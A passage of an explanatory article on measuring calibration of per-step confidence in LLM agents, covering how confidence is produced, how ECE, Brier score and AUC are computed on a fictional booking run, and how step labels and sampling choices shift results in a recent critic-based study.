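# Calibration of per-step confidence in LLM agents: what ECE, Brier score and AUC measure and what they miss

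## What does an agent's per-step confidence claim?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking through a website, running commands on a computer or searching the web. A task can take dozens of actions, and a bad action early on can ruin everything that follows. Developers want a warning before that happens, so they attach a confidence to each action. This is a number between 0 and 1 (or a percentage) that expresses how likely things are to go right.

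Confidence is well calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the actions given 70% confidence are right. Researchers mostly evaluate it with three metrics. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and observed frequency, the Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how reliably right actions get higher confidence than wrong ones. All three require a judgment of what counts as right, but an agent's confidence at a given step may refer to the next action or to the whole task. Published methods differ on this, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was evaluated.

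### The loop, and one run through it

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop a form that many later agents use. The agent receives an observation, such as the text of a web page. The model reads it along with the history so far and proposes an action. The environment executes the action and returns feedback, which becomes the next observation. The model may also write out its reasoning, but this changes nothing outside the model and brings no feedback. In a web-navigation prompt from *AgentBench* (2023), a set of tests for agents, the model gets a piece of the page's HTML, the task, the list of previous actions and a lettered menu of page elements to act on, with "None of the above" as option A.

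A step is one proposed action plus the feedback it brings. A run is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt (called a "trajectory" or "episode" in many papers).

*Mind2Web* (2023), a dataset of tasks on websites, stores each task as a description and a sequence of steps, each pairing a page element with the operation to perform on it. One task, reprinted in *CogAgent* (2023), is to find the cheapest flight-and-hotel package from Kathmandu to Shanghai, leaving on 2 May and returning on 5 May, with a double room and the default flights. Suppose an agent attempts this task on a form that already contains the two cities. The steps and numbers below are fictional.

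| Step | Proposed action | Feedback | Confidence that the step is right | Step label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "Flight + Hotel" | The package form opens | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | Choose 2 May to 5 May in the calendar | Both dates appear in the form | 0.60 | 1 |
| 3 | Click "Search" | A list of packages appears, in the site's recommended order | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | Click the top package | The page of that package opens | 0.80 | 0 |
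| 5 | Select "Double room" | The room appears in the basket | 0.85 | 1 |
| 6 | Check out with the default flights | The site confirms the booking | 0.70 | 1 |

The step label depends only on the click itself. It is 1 if the task calls for that click at that stage and 0 otherwise. One of the six clicks was wrong because the agent opened the package at the top of the list when a cheaper one was further down. No later click corrected the mistake, so the run failed.

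The agent uses its confidence to decide what to do with a proposed action. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes three options at that point: the agent executes the action, reconsiders it, or defers to a human reviewer. Suppose the agent executes at 0.75 or above, reconsiders between 0.65 and 0.75, and defers below 0.65. The reviewer then gets step 2, which is correct but may have scored low because the calendar is fiddly. The agent reconsiders step 6, which is also correct, and executes the wrong click, which scored 0.80. None of the six scores is absurd on its own, but their order lets the mistake through because two correct steps score lower than the wrong one.

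### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to ask the agent to write its confidence next to its action, which requires only text from the model. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the agent write the action on one line and a whole number from 0 to 100 on the next, inside a tag. If the tag is missing or malformed, the software fills in 0.5. The model can also state its confidence in words. In one of the methods that *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares, the model picks a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and the researchers space the phrases evenly between 0 and 1. But a stated confidence is generated text like any other. In the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that it may match frequencies on average without reliably reflecting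 the model's internal state in a particular case.

Confidence can also be computed from token probabilities, without asking the model to report it. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Perplexity summarises how improbable the tokens it wrote were. Zeng and colleagues use one divided by the action's perplexity as a confidence score, which equals the geometric mean of the action's token probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens at each position, and a small spread converts into a confidence near 1.

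Both quantities capture uncertainty about wording as well as substance, a weakness that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out for ordinary answers in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. An agent that is equally likely to write "click Search" or "press the Search button" splits its probability between the two, although both do the same thing. Token probabilities can also be unavailable. On one live-web benchmark, the provider returned none for 1,289 of Zeng and colleagues' 2,819 calls, so they had to use 0.5 for those steps.

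In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability that the model assigned to "(A)", which they call P(True). For an agent, the proposed action replaces the proposed answer. This largely removes the wording problem, because the probability is for a verdict on the action rather than for one phrasing of it. When token probabilities are unavailable, one can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, as *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) does.

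Confidence can be estimated from agreement among samples, without asking the model how confident it is. The model proposes the next action several times, and the share of samples that agree is the confidence. If eight samples out of ten click the top package, the confidence is 0.8. Sampling multiplies the compute needed for every step. Someone also has to decide which actions count as the same, which is harder for actions than for sentences. Lin, Lan and colleagues give the example of two differently written database queries that return the same result, while two identical calls to a service may return different results if something has changed in between. The samples can also share the same mistake, which gives a wrong action high confidence.

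A critic is a model that scores a proposed step before execution. It receives the task, the current page, the history and the proposed action. It can run on the same underlying model as the agent, as in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, where only the prompt and the information in it differ. Their own method also gives the critic up to four records of similar actions from earlier runs, two that a model later judged productive and two that it judged unproductive, each with the confidence the critic gave at the time. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, also train a model specifically to output a score. The methods overlap, since a critic can state its number in words or supply a P(True).

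### Right steps in failed runs

How a number arises does not settle what it is about. Zeng and colleagues want the probability that the proposed action will advance the task. Hathidara's prompt asks the agent how confident it is that the present run will ultimately succeed. If "history" stands for the task, all earlier actions and their feedback, up to the current observation, the two targets are:

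- step-correctness confidence: P(this step is right | history, proposed action)
- eventual-success confidence: P(the run succeeds | history)

(In Hathidara's format the agent writes the number after the action, so the proposed action can influence eventual-success confidence as well.)

Question answering has a similar distinction between P(True), the probability that a particular answer is correct, and P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has proposed any answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), using the share of correct answers among 30 samples per question as the target. An agent's confidence at the start of a run that it will eventually succeed is similar to P(IK). This confidence can be accurate merely because the agent recognises that the task is hard, even if it cannot judge whether its next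 click is right.

At step 5 of the booking, the agent selects a double room, as the task requires, so a step-correctness confidence of 0.85 is reasonable or slightly low. But the basket already contains the wrong package, and unless the agent is likely to correct that mistake, the chance of eventual success is near zero. Someone who reads the 0.85 as a forecast for the whole booking will therefore be far too confident in the run.

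In another version of the run, the agent sees a notice on the package page after step 4 that cheaper offers exist. It goes back to the list, opens the cheapest package and books it. The click at step 4 was still wrong, but the run succeeds. If the agent tends to notice such things, an eventual-success confidence of 0.80 at step 4 would have been reasonable, while a step-correctness confidence of 0.80 would have been as misplaced as before.

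How often a run succeeds despite a wrong step depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Formal work sometimes assumes that no failed step can be repaired, so a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do. Lin, Lan and colleagues note that this assumption does not fit agents that retry a failed call or change their plan. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, distinguish actions by whether their effects last. Searching and opening pages leave almost nothing behind, so an agent can easily drop one line of enquiry and start another, whereas shell commands create files and alter code that later steps must work with. The booking contains both kinds of action. If the agent opens the wrong package, it can click the back button, but if it checks out with that package, there may be a cancellation fee.

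A wrong step can also be harmless even if no later step corrects it. Mavi and colleagues show a school mathematics problem in which the agent assumed that two children were 5 and 15 years old, although the question never gave their ages. The answer depended only on the sum of the ages, and the agent got it right.

A run from Li and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a stated confidence rates the current step or forecasts the success of the whole run. The agent had to find a man who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It stated a confidence with every tool call, giving 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% for its first four searches, 85% when it opened the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels, and 90% and 95% as it confirmed that he was the answer. The fourth search had the lowest confidence, but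 it combined the clues and produced the lead. If the numbers rate the steps, they seem to be in the wrong order. If they forecast the run, 55% was low for an attempt three steps from success, but a single run can't show that the forecast was wrong, because forecasts of 55% should come true only about half the time. Li and colleagues favour another reading of the earliest numbers, which is that they reflect the agent's view of search directions it later abandoned.

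### Why a step is harder to mark than an answer

A trivia question usually has a reference answer, and the response is complete before anyone marks it. A step offers neither convenience.

Several next steps may be equally good. At step 4 the agent could have clicked the cheapest package directly, or first sorted the list by price. Both lead to the right booking, but a dataset that stores one sequence per task contains at most one of them, and a marker who compares clicks with that sequence will mark the other wrong. Hathidara concludes that in long tasks with many valid paths the correctness of a single step is ill-defined, and that only the eventual outcome can serve as a label. This is somewhat overstated, since some clicks are wrong on any reasonable view, and a reviewer still has to intervene at particular steps. But steps with several valid options are hard to label, and benchmarks use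 quite different rules for them.

The confidence in a step must also be produced before the step is executed, when its effect is still unknown. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a shell command that is valid and relevant to the task but fails because a file or a permission is missing, which can't be seen from the command itself. The calendar at step 2 is a mild case, since the click may look correct and the site may still fail to register the second date. A step-correctness confidence is therefore partly a forecast about the environment, unlike confidence in a finished answer.

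Sometimes the feedback after a step doesn't settle whether the step was correct. In the version of the booking where the agent opens the top package, sees the notice and goes back, the click could count as a mistake, because the agent had to change course, or as harmless exploration. Zeng and colleagues use instructions of both kinds for different purposes. A model that reviews finished runs may count a step as unproductive if the agent had to retry or change its approach, while a more lenient judge accepts reasonable, harmless exploration. Step 6 of the failed booking is hard to label for a different reason. The table gives it a 1 because the task calls for a checkout at that stage, but this checkout buys the wrong package. A reviewer who asks whether the click helps given the run's actual state would stop it.

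The outcome of a whole run is much easier to label. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which estimates the probability of success from the text of a run, relies on a verifier in the environment that reports whether the agent completed the task. Every step then inherits the run's label. All six steps of the failed booking get a 0, including four clicks that were clearly right, and every step of the repaired booking gets a 1, including the wrong click. Run outcomes can show whether an agent foresees its failures, but they can't show a reviewer which click to fix within a single run.

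## How are ECE, the Brier score and AUC computed from agent steps?

Once the steps are labeled, all three metrics are computed from a list of confidence-label pairs. Each step i has a confidence c_i between 0 and 1 and a label y_i, which is 1 if the step was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the confidence is a forecast for the whole run, y_i is the run's outcome and the calculation is the same. Researchers usually pool the steps from all tasks into one list of n pairs, so the metrics don't depend on which task each step came from.

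Pooling gives long runs more weight, since a run of thirty steps contributes ten times as many pairs as a run of three. This can greatly change the base rate (the share of items with label 1). When Hathidara tested an untrained agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent succeeded in 20% of its runs, but only 6% of its steps belonged to successful runs, so failed runs must have been about four times as long on average as successful ones.

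Ten made-up steps are enough to work through all three metrics. Five have confidence 0.9, and four of them are right. The other five have confidence 0.5, and one of them is right. The base rate of correct steps is 0.5.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, one divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and sorts the steps into them by confidence. Each bin b then has a number of steps n_b, a mean confidence conf_b and an accuracy acc_b, which is the share of its steps that are right. ECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of steps:

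ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) traces ECE to Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues (2015) and Guo and colleagues (2017).

In the example, the steps with confidence 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.8, so the gap is 0.1. The steps with confidence 0.5 have an accuracy of 0.2, so the gap is 0.3. Each group contains half of the steps, so ECE is 0.20. The agent is overconfident in both groups.

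If the agent had stated 0.8 and 0.2 instead, confidence would match accuracy in both groups and ECE would be 0. ECE would also be 0 if the agent had stated 0.5 on all ten steps, because half of them are right. Those identical scores would give a reviewer no reason to check one step before another, so a low ECE doesn't show that an agent can tell its right steps from its wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that, for language models in general, stating the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE towards zero.

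### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Each of the four right steps at 0.9 adds a squared error of 0.01, and the wrong one adds 0.81. Each step at 0.5 adds 0.25, whether right or wrong. The sum is 2.10 over ten steps, so the Brier score is 0.21. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.5 with 0.2 lowers the score to 0.16, while giving every step a confidence of 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

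The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they expected. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the value of today's version. The formula works for agents without any change because such a score does not depend on whether a human or a machine issued the probabilities, as *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out.

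The technical name for the property Brier was after is that the score is strictly proper. This means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and only by stating it. Suppose a step has probability p of being right and the agent states c. The expected squared error is

E[(c − y)²] = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

If a step succeeds with probability p and the agent states confidence c, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the outcome and doesn't depend on c, while the second is zero only if c equals p. For a step with p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 0.9 gives 0.25, where lower is better. Without the squaring, the score would be the distance |c − y| between the confidence and the outcome y. Stating 0.7 would then give 0.42 and stating 1 would give 0.30, so the agent would score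 better by exaggerating. ECE isn't strictly proper either, because an agent that can tell its good steps from its bad ones may score no better than one that always states the base rate.

### What a Brier score is made of

A Brier score of 0.21 alone doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or can't tell right steps from wrong ones. Brier already distinguished these two problems. He sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bins to compare them with how often it rained, and noted that a good match doesn't by itself make forecasts useful, because the most useful ones are near 0 or 1.

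Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) is the usual reference for splitting the score into parts. Group the steps by stated confidence, and let n_k be the number of steps with confidence c_k and a_k their accuracy. With base rate p:

- reliability = Σ_k (n_k / n) × (c_k − a_k)²
- resolution = Σ_k (n_k / n) × (a_k − p)²
- uncertainty = p(1 − p)
- Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

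Reliability uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them instead of taking their absolute values, so a small value is good despite the name. Resolution is large when accuracy differs between the groups, which means the confidence separates right steps from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the labels.

The gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 in the example give a reliability of (0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.05. The accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2 are both 0.3 away from the base rate of 0.5, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.05 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.21, as before.

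This works because the mean squared error within a group equals the squared gap plus the variance of the labels, a_k(1 − a_k). For the steps at 0.9, that is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, and for the steps at 0.5 it is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Their average is again 0.21. The average label variance within groups, 0.16, equals the total uncertainty of 0.25 minus the resolution of 0.09.

Restating the confidences as 0.8 and 0.2 removes the reliability term without changing the resolution, so the score drops to 0.16. Stating 0.5 every time removes both the reliability term and the resolution. The score ends up higher than it was originally, because the lost resolution is larger than the reliability term.

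### Comparison with a constant

A Brier score means little without the base rate. If 5% of an agent's steps are right, it can score below 0.05 by stating 0.05 every time, whereas at a base rate of 0.5 a constant can't do better than 0.25. In general, a constant equal to the base rate p scores p(1 − p), and the Brier skill score compares an agent with that constant:

skill = 1 − Brier / (p(1 − p))

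Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, a constant forecast of the base rate has a skill of 0, and anything worse than that constant has a negative skill. The agent in the example has a skill of 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16, which rises to 0.36 with confidences of 0.8 and 0.2. Brier compared ten real rain forecasts with a constant forecast. It rained three times, so a constant 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on his scale, which is double the one used here. The forecaster scored 0.19, which gives a skill of 0.55.

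Confidence scores for agents can do much worse. Zeng and colleagues compared seven methods on recorded Mind2Web tasks with the model GPT-5.4. Their own method, the critic that sees records of earlier runs, had the lowest Brier score, at 0.206. But only 19.4% of the steps were right, so a constant confidence of 0.194 would have scored 0.156, which gives the critic a skill of −0.32. The critic's reliability term must therefore exceed its resolution by 0.05. The critic does separate right from wrong steps to some extent, but its confidence scores are so far from the observed frequencies that its Brier score is still worse than the constant's.

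Any constant from 0 to 0.41 would have beaten 0.206 on Mind2Web, so the result doesn't depend on knowing the base rate before labelling the steps. An agent that stated 0 every time would have scored 0.194. Brier was also concerned that the constant has an unfair advantage because nobody knows the base rate in advance, and he suggested estimating it from climate records. In his example, a poor estimate of 0.2 instead of 0.3 would have raised the constant's score only from 0.42 to 0.44.

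Comparing the Brier score with that of a constant forecast also changes how impressive an improvement looks. Hathidara trained several versions of an agent to forecast the success of its runs, and the Brier score over all steps fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 4.6% to 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, depending on the version, and forecasting that percentage at every step would also score between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara therefore attributes much of the drop to the agent having learned how rarely it succeeds.

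### The area under the ROC curve

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right step has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong step. With n₁ right steps and n₀ wrong ones, there are n₁ × n₀ pairs to compare:

AUC = (pairs in which the right step is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (n₁ × n₀)

An AUC of 1 means that every right step has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and random confidences give an expected AUC of 0.5. AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of right steps above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong steps above it as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. This area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs, meaning pairs of one right and one wrong step in which the right step has the higher confidence.

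Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. They credited Green and Swets with linking the area to pairs, and Bamber with connecting it to an older rank test. In their example, a reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". This gave 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, and the AUC was 0.893.

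The ten agent steps make 25 pairs of one right step and one wrong step. In 16 of them, the right step has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5. Eight pairs are tied, four at each value, and each tie counts as half. In the last pair, the right step has 0.5 and the wrong one 0.9. AUC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80.

Here are all the metrics for four ways of stating confidence on the same ten steps, with a separate bin for each stated value.

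| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Skill | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

AUC is the same in the first three rows because it depends only on the order of the confidences. An agent that stated 0.02 and 0.01 would still have an AUC of 0.80, but its ECE would be 0.485.

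In practice, recalibrating a score can lower its ECE and Brier score while barely changing its AUC. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) graded one confidence per run and applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that fits a single number to labelled data and uses it to make all confidences more or less extreme. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this cut the ECE of a score based on the agent's last step from 0.424 to 0.139 and its Brier score from 0.413 to 0.258. The AUC went from 0.614 to 0.610. Applying one temperature to all the data can't change AUC, so the small difference probably came from the paper's use of cross-validation, which can fit a slightly different temperature to each part of the data.

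Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful for deployment than calibration, but that depends on how people use the confidence. A rule such as "defer to a human below 0.65" requires calibrated confidence, whereas a reviewer who checks the three least confident steps of a run uses only the ranking. Pooled AUC is still an imperfect measure of the ranking within a run, since nearly all of its pairs combine steps from different tasks.

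### Bins and small samples

The third row of the table shows that wide bins can lower ECE by letting opposite errors cancel. The agent is overconfident by 0.1 when its confidence is 0.9 and underconfident by 0.1 when its confidence is 0.1. ECE is 0.10 if the two confidence values fall into separate bins. With a single bin for all ten steps, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so ECE is 0.

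Hathidara uses ten bins of equal width, a common choice. Language models often output round numbers such as 80% or 90%, which lie exactly on the edges of these bins, so the result can depend on which neighboring bin the software puts them in. The alternative is to give every bin the same number of steps. But if hundreds of steps share a confidence of 0.9, the software has to split identical values between bins or let the bins hold unequal numbers of steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues warn that the number and kind of bins can change which method scores best. Comparing ECE values across papers is therefore risky unless the papers use the same bins.

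Binning also affects Murphy's split, whose three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all steps in a bin have the same confidence. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that wider bins require two more terms, for the variance of the confidences within each bin and for their covariance with the outcomes. In 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, leaving out these terms made the sum up to 25% larger than the true Brier score when there were few bins. The reliability term was zero with one bin and tended to grow with the number of bins.

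Narrow bins contain few steps, so chance alone can raise ECE. Suppose an agent is perfectly calibrated, so that its steps at 0.8 are right with probability 0.8 and its steps at 0.2 are right with probability 0.2. With five steps in each group, ECE is 0 only if exactly four of the steps at 0.8 and one of the steps at 0.2 turn out right. Because ECE uses absolute values, gaps in either direction raise it, and the agent's expected ECE is 0.13. With 500 independent steps in each group, it would be about 0.014.

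This bias is often minor for pooled results. Zeng and colleagues, for example, report ECE values of 0.17 or higher on live websites, with between 2,550 and 2,881 steps per model. The bias becomes serious when researchers compute ECE separately for each step number, because few runs reach step 25 and the bins for that step are nearly empty. Shrinking samples could therefore partly explain an apparent rise in ECE towards the end of long runs.

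The Brier score doesn't have this bias, because it averages over steps without first estimating an accuracy for each bin. The bias does affect the reliability and resolution terms that the score can be split into. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* finds that this split makes the score a forecaster could reach by recalibrating look too good. The ten steps are an extreme case. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.2 achieve an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16 because they equal the accuracies of those same steps, and they probably wouldn't match the accuracies of ten new steps. Anyone who recalibrates an agent should fit the correction on some tasks and compute the metrics on others.

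### Steps of the same run are not independent

Three thousand steps may come from only two or three hundred tasks, and errors within a task can be related. If an agent lands on the wrong page, it may take several wrong steps in a row, and a critic that misreads the page may misjudge all of them. In experiments on real agent runs, Lin, Lan and colleagues found that step errors are coupled. The dependence is complete for eventual-success confidence, because all steps of a run share one label. Ten runs of thirty steps each yield 300 labels but only ten outcomes. If half of the runs succeed, treating the labels as independent gives the success rate a standard error of 0.03 instead of the correct 0.16.

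The usual formulas don't correct for this. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error for AUC that allows for each scan appearing in many pairs, but it assumes that the scans are independent, which is reasonable for 109 different patients. For the ten agent steps, with their AUC of 0.80, the formula gives a standard error of 0.15. Two standard errors below 0.80 is 0.49, so the result would be compatible with no ability to rank even if the ten steps came from ten different tasks.

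A better approach is to resample whole tasks, a method called the cluster bootstrap. With 200 tasks, each resample consists of 200 random draws with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes all of the task's steps from every attempt, because attempts at the same task share its difficulty. One computes the metric on each of a thousand or more resamples, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

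Hathidara used this method for agents trained by acting in a live environment. For agents trained on recorded runs, Hathidara resampled individual steps and warned that the resulting intervals understate the uncertainty.

When two methods face the same tasks, it is better to draw the same tasks for both and compute an interval for the difference between their scores. On the first three steps of each run in Hathidara's live experiment, the untrained agent had an AUC of 0.689 (interval 0.640 to 0.733) and one of the trained versions had 0.761 (0.716 to 0.798). The interval for the difference runs from 0.026 to 0.112, which excludes zero even though the two separate intervals overlap. This is because a hard task tends to affect both agents, so its effect mostly cancels out in the comparison. The main results table of Zeng and colleagues has no intervals, so its smaller differences are hard to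 interpret, such as AUCs of 0.776 and 0.765 for two methods on phone tasks.

Resampling by task doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE, and tends to add to it, because a resample with repeated tasks contains fewer distinct ones. It also assumes that tasks are independent, which is false for the critic of Zeng and colleagues, whose confidence in one task depends on which tasks came before. For one comparison, they ran a stream of 150 tasks in five random orders, which captures the variation due to task order.

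### Missing confidences

Filling in 0.5 for a missing confidence, as Hathidara and Zeng and colleagues do, affects every metric. A filled step adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, whatever its label. In the AUC, it ties with all other filled steps, and it ranks above every step with a confidence below 0.5 and below every step with a confidence above 0.5.

Suppose the agent had written no confidence for the five steps at 0.5 in the example, and 0.5 had been filled in for them. The metrics would be the same as before, including the AUC of 0.80. But the agent would have stated 0.9 on all five steps where it gave a confidence, so the AUC on those steps alone would be 0.50. The ranking would come entirely from the agent's tendency to leave out its confidence on wrong steps. That tendency may be useful to a reviewer, but it isn't an ability to state confidence.

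Filling in missing confidence values can also hide a relationship between stated confidence and success. For the untrained agent's recorded ALFWorld runs, Hathidara reports an AUC of 0.517 with missing values filled in and 0.610 on only the steps where the agent stated a confidence. On TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the AUCs are 0.578 and 0.619. On WebShop, a simulated shop, the agent stated a confidence on only 265 steps, two of them from successful runs, which is too few to estimate AUC.

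Filling in missing scores with 0.5 can even lower the ECE of a poorly calibrated method. On live websites, Zeng and colleagues had to fill in nearly half of the perplexity scores for GPT-5.4 but none for the other two models. The ECE was 0.440 for GPT-5.4, 0.575 for GPT-4.1 and 0.652 for Qwen3-Next. About 30% of GPT-5.4's steps were right. If that also holds for the steps with missing scores, a filled-in 0.5 is off by only 0.2, while the other scores must be off by about 0.65 on average to produce an ECE of 0.440. The filled-in values would then have made the method look better calibrated than it was. A paper that fills in missing scores should report how many there were and also give the metrics for the remaining steps.

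## How well do current methods score, and how much depends on the labels?

Zeng and colleagues scored agent steps with seven methods in twelve settings, pairing each of four benchmarks with three language models. Their own method, the Critic Experience Bank, has the best or equal-best ECE, Brier score and AUC in all twelve. How good those scores are is harder to judge, because they depend on who decides which steps were right. When a more lenient grader relabels the steps, the AUC of the same confidences changes by about 0.1 in some settings. On one benchmark, a Brier score goes from worse than a constant forecast to clearly better.

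### How the experience bank works

The critic is an ordinary language model that receives no extra training. Only its prompt changes as the agent works through more tasks:

1. Before the agent executes an action, the critic gives it a score between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence reason. Besides the usual inputs, the critic sees the agent's reasoning for the action and its own earlier scores in the run.
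2. When the run is over, the same model reads it from start to finish and labels every step as productive or unproductive. It does this five times with some randomness, and the majority decides.
3. The software stores each step in the bank with its task, page and feedback, the critic's original score, and a note on whether that score fell on the correct side of 0.5.
4. When the agent proposes a new action, the software searches the bank for steps with similar wording in the task, page and action. It adds the two closest productive steps and the two closest unproductive ones to the critic's prompt.

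The prompt instructs the critic to treat these records as evidence about its own errors. If the critic gave a similar step a high score and that step turned out to be unproductive, it should score the new step lower. Suppose the booking agent once opened the top hotel in a list when the task asked for the cheapest, and the critic gave that click 0.80. That record would probably appear at step 4 of the Shanghai booking and give the critic a reason to score the same click lower.

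The bank starts empty and needs no human labels. It changes only between runs, so information learned after a run can't affect that run's scores.

### What the study compared

The four benchmarks are Mind2Web, with 1,009 tasks on recorded web pages; Mind2Web-Live, with 232 tasks on live websites; AMEX, with 1,000 tasks on Android phones; and InterCode-Bash, with 200 shell tasks. In Mind2Web, the agent sees the recorded next page whatever it clicks. The models are GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next. In each setting, a single model acts as agent, critic and hindsight labeller.

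Four of the six rival methods are familiar: perplexity, entropy, stated confidence and P(True). The fifth has the critic reason about the action before giving a confidence from 0 to 100. The sixth, PRO, samples five completions and computes a confidence from their probabilities. None of the six uses earlier runs, so the comparison is partly between a critic with memory and critics without it. Stated confidence and PRO are also scored on their own actions, so their main results cover different steps from those of the other methods.

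### Four rules and a judge

Each benchmark needs a rule for deciding that a step was right, and the four rules have little in common.

On Mind2Web, a step passes if the agent picks an element that the dataset accepts and uses the same type of operation as the reference. Only 16% to 19% of steps pass, depending on the model. On AMEX, Zeng and colleagues score only taps, and a tap passes if it lands inside the box around the spot that a human touched. Between 59% and 69% of taps pass.

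Real websites offer no fixed sequence of steps to match, so each Mind2Web-Live task has key nodes, which are pages, elements or values that a run has to reach. If only the steps that reach a key node counted as right, 13.7% of steps would pass, and the clicks leading up to a node would count as wrong. Zeng and colleagues therefore count every step up to the last key node the run reaches as right and every later step as wrong, which raises the share to between 26% and 30%. In the repaired booking, the click on the wrong package would count as right, because the agent reached the correct package afterwards. The rule also puts all the right steps in a run before all the wrong ones, so a confidence score that fell with each step would rank the steps within every run perfectly.

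InterCode-Bash computes a reward from the state that the commands produce. A command counts as correct if it raises the reward by more than 0.05. The last command also counts as correct if the reward is at least 0.7 and hasn't dropped. About 41% of commands pass. A command that only lists the files in a folder may well fail this test, even if the agent needed the list to choose its next command.

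Zeng and colleagues suspected that such rules penalize exploration and alternative routes too heavily, so they had GPT-5.4 relabel the steps. On Mind2Web and AMEX, the model was given the whole run, with the agent's reasoning and the reference action for each step. It accepted steps that served the same purpose as the reference action, made some progress or were reasonable, harmless exploration. It rejected steps that used clearly wrong controls, took destructive actions absent from the reference or repeated actions without making progress.

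The judge agrees with the rules on 74% to 82% of steps, but on Mind2Web the agreement is weaker than it looks. For GPT-5.4, the rule marks 19.4% of steps as right and the judge marks 31.7%, and the two agree on 74.5%. Labelling every step as wrong would match the rule on 80.6%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), is 0.34 when calculated from these figures.

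Most disagreements are steps that only the judge accepts, as one would expect if the judge is lenient. But the judge also calls about a third of the steps that pass the rule unproductive (6.6% of all steps), even though the agent chose an accepted element and the right type of operation. Some of these rejections may be sound, because the rule ignores the text that the agent types and so passes a step that enters the wrong date in the correct field. Others may be mistakes by the judge. On AMEX with the same model, the judge rejects almost no steps that the rule accepts, and the share of steps labelled right rises from 68.7% under the rule to 87.5% under the judge.

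Zeng and colleagues say that agreement alone can't show which set of labels better captures whether a step was productive. Both sets are proxies, so good scores on only one of them are weaker evidence that a method works than they appear.

### Scores under both sets of labels

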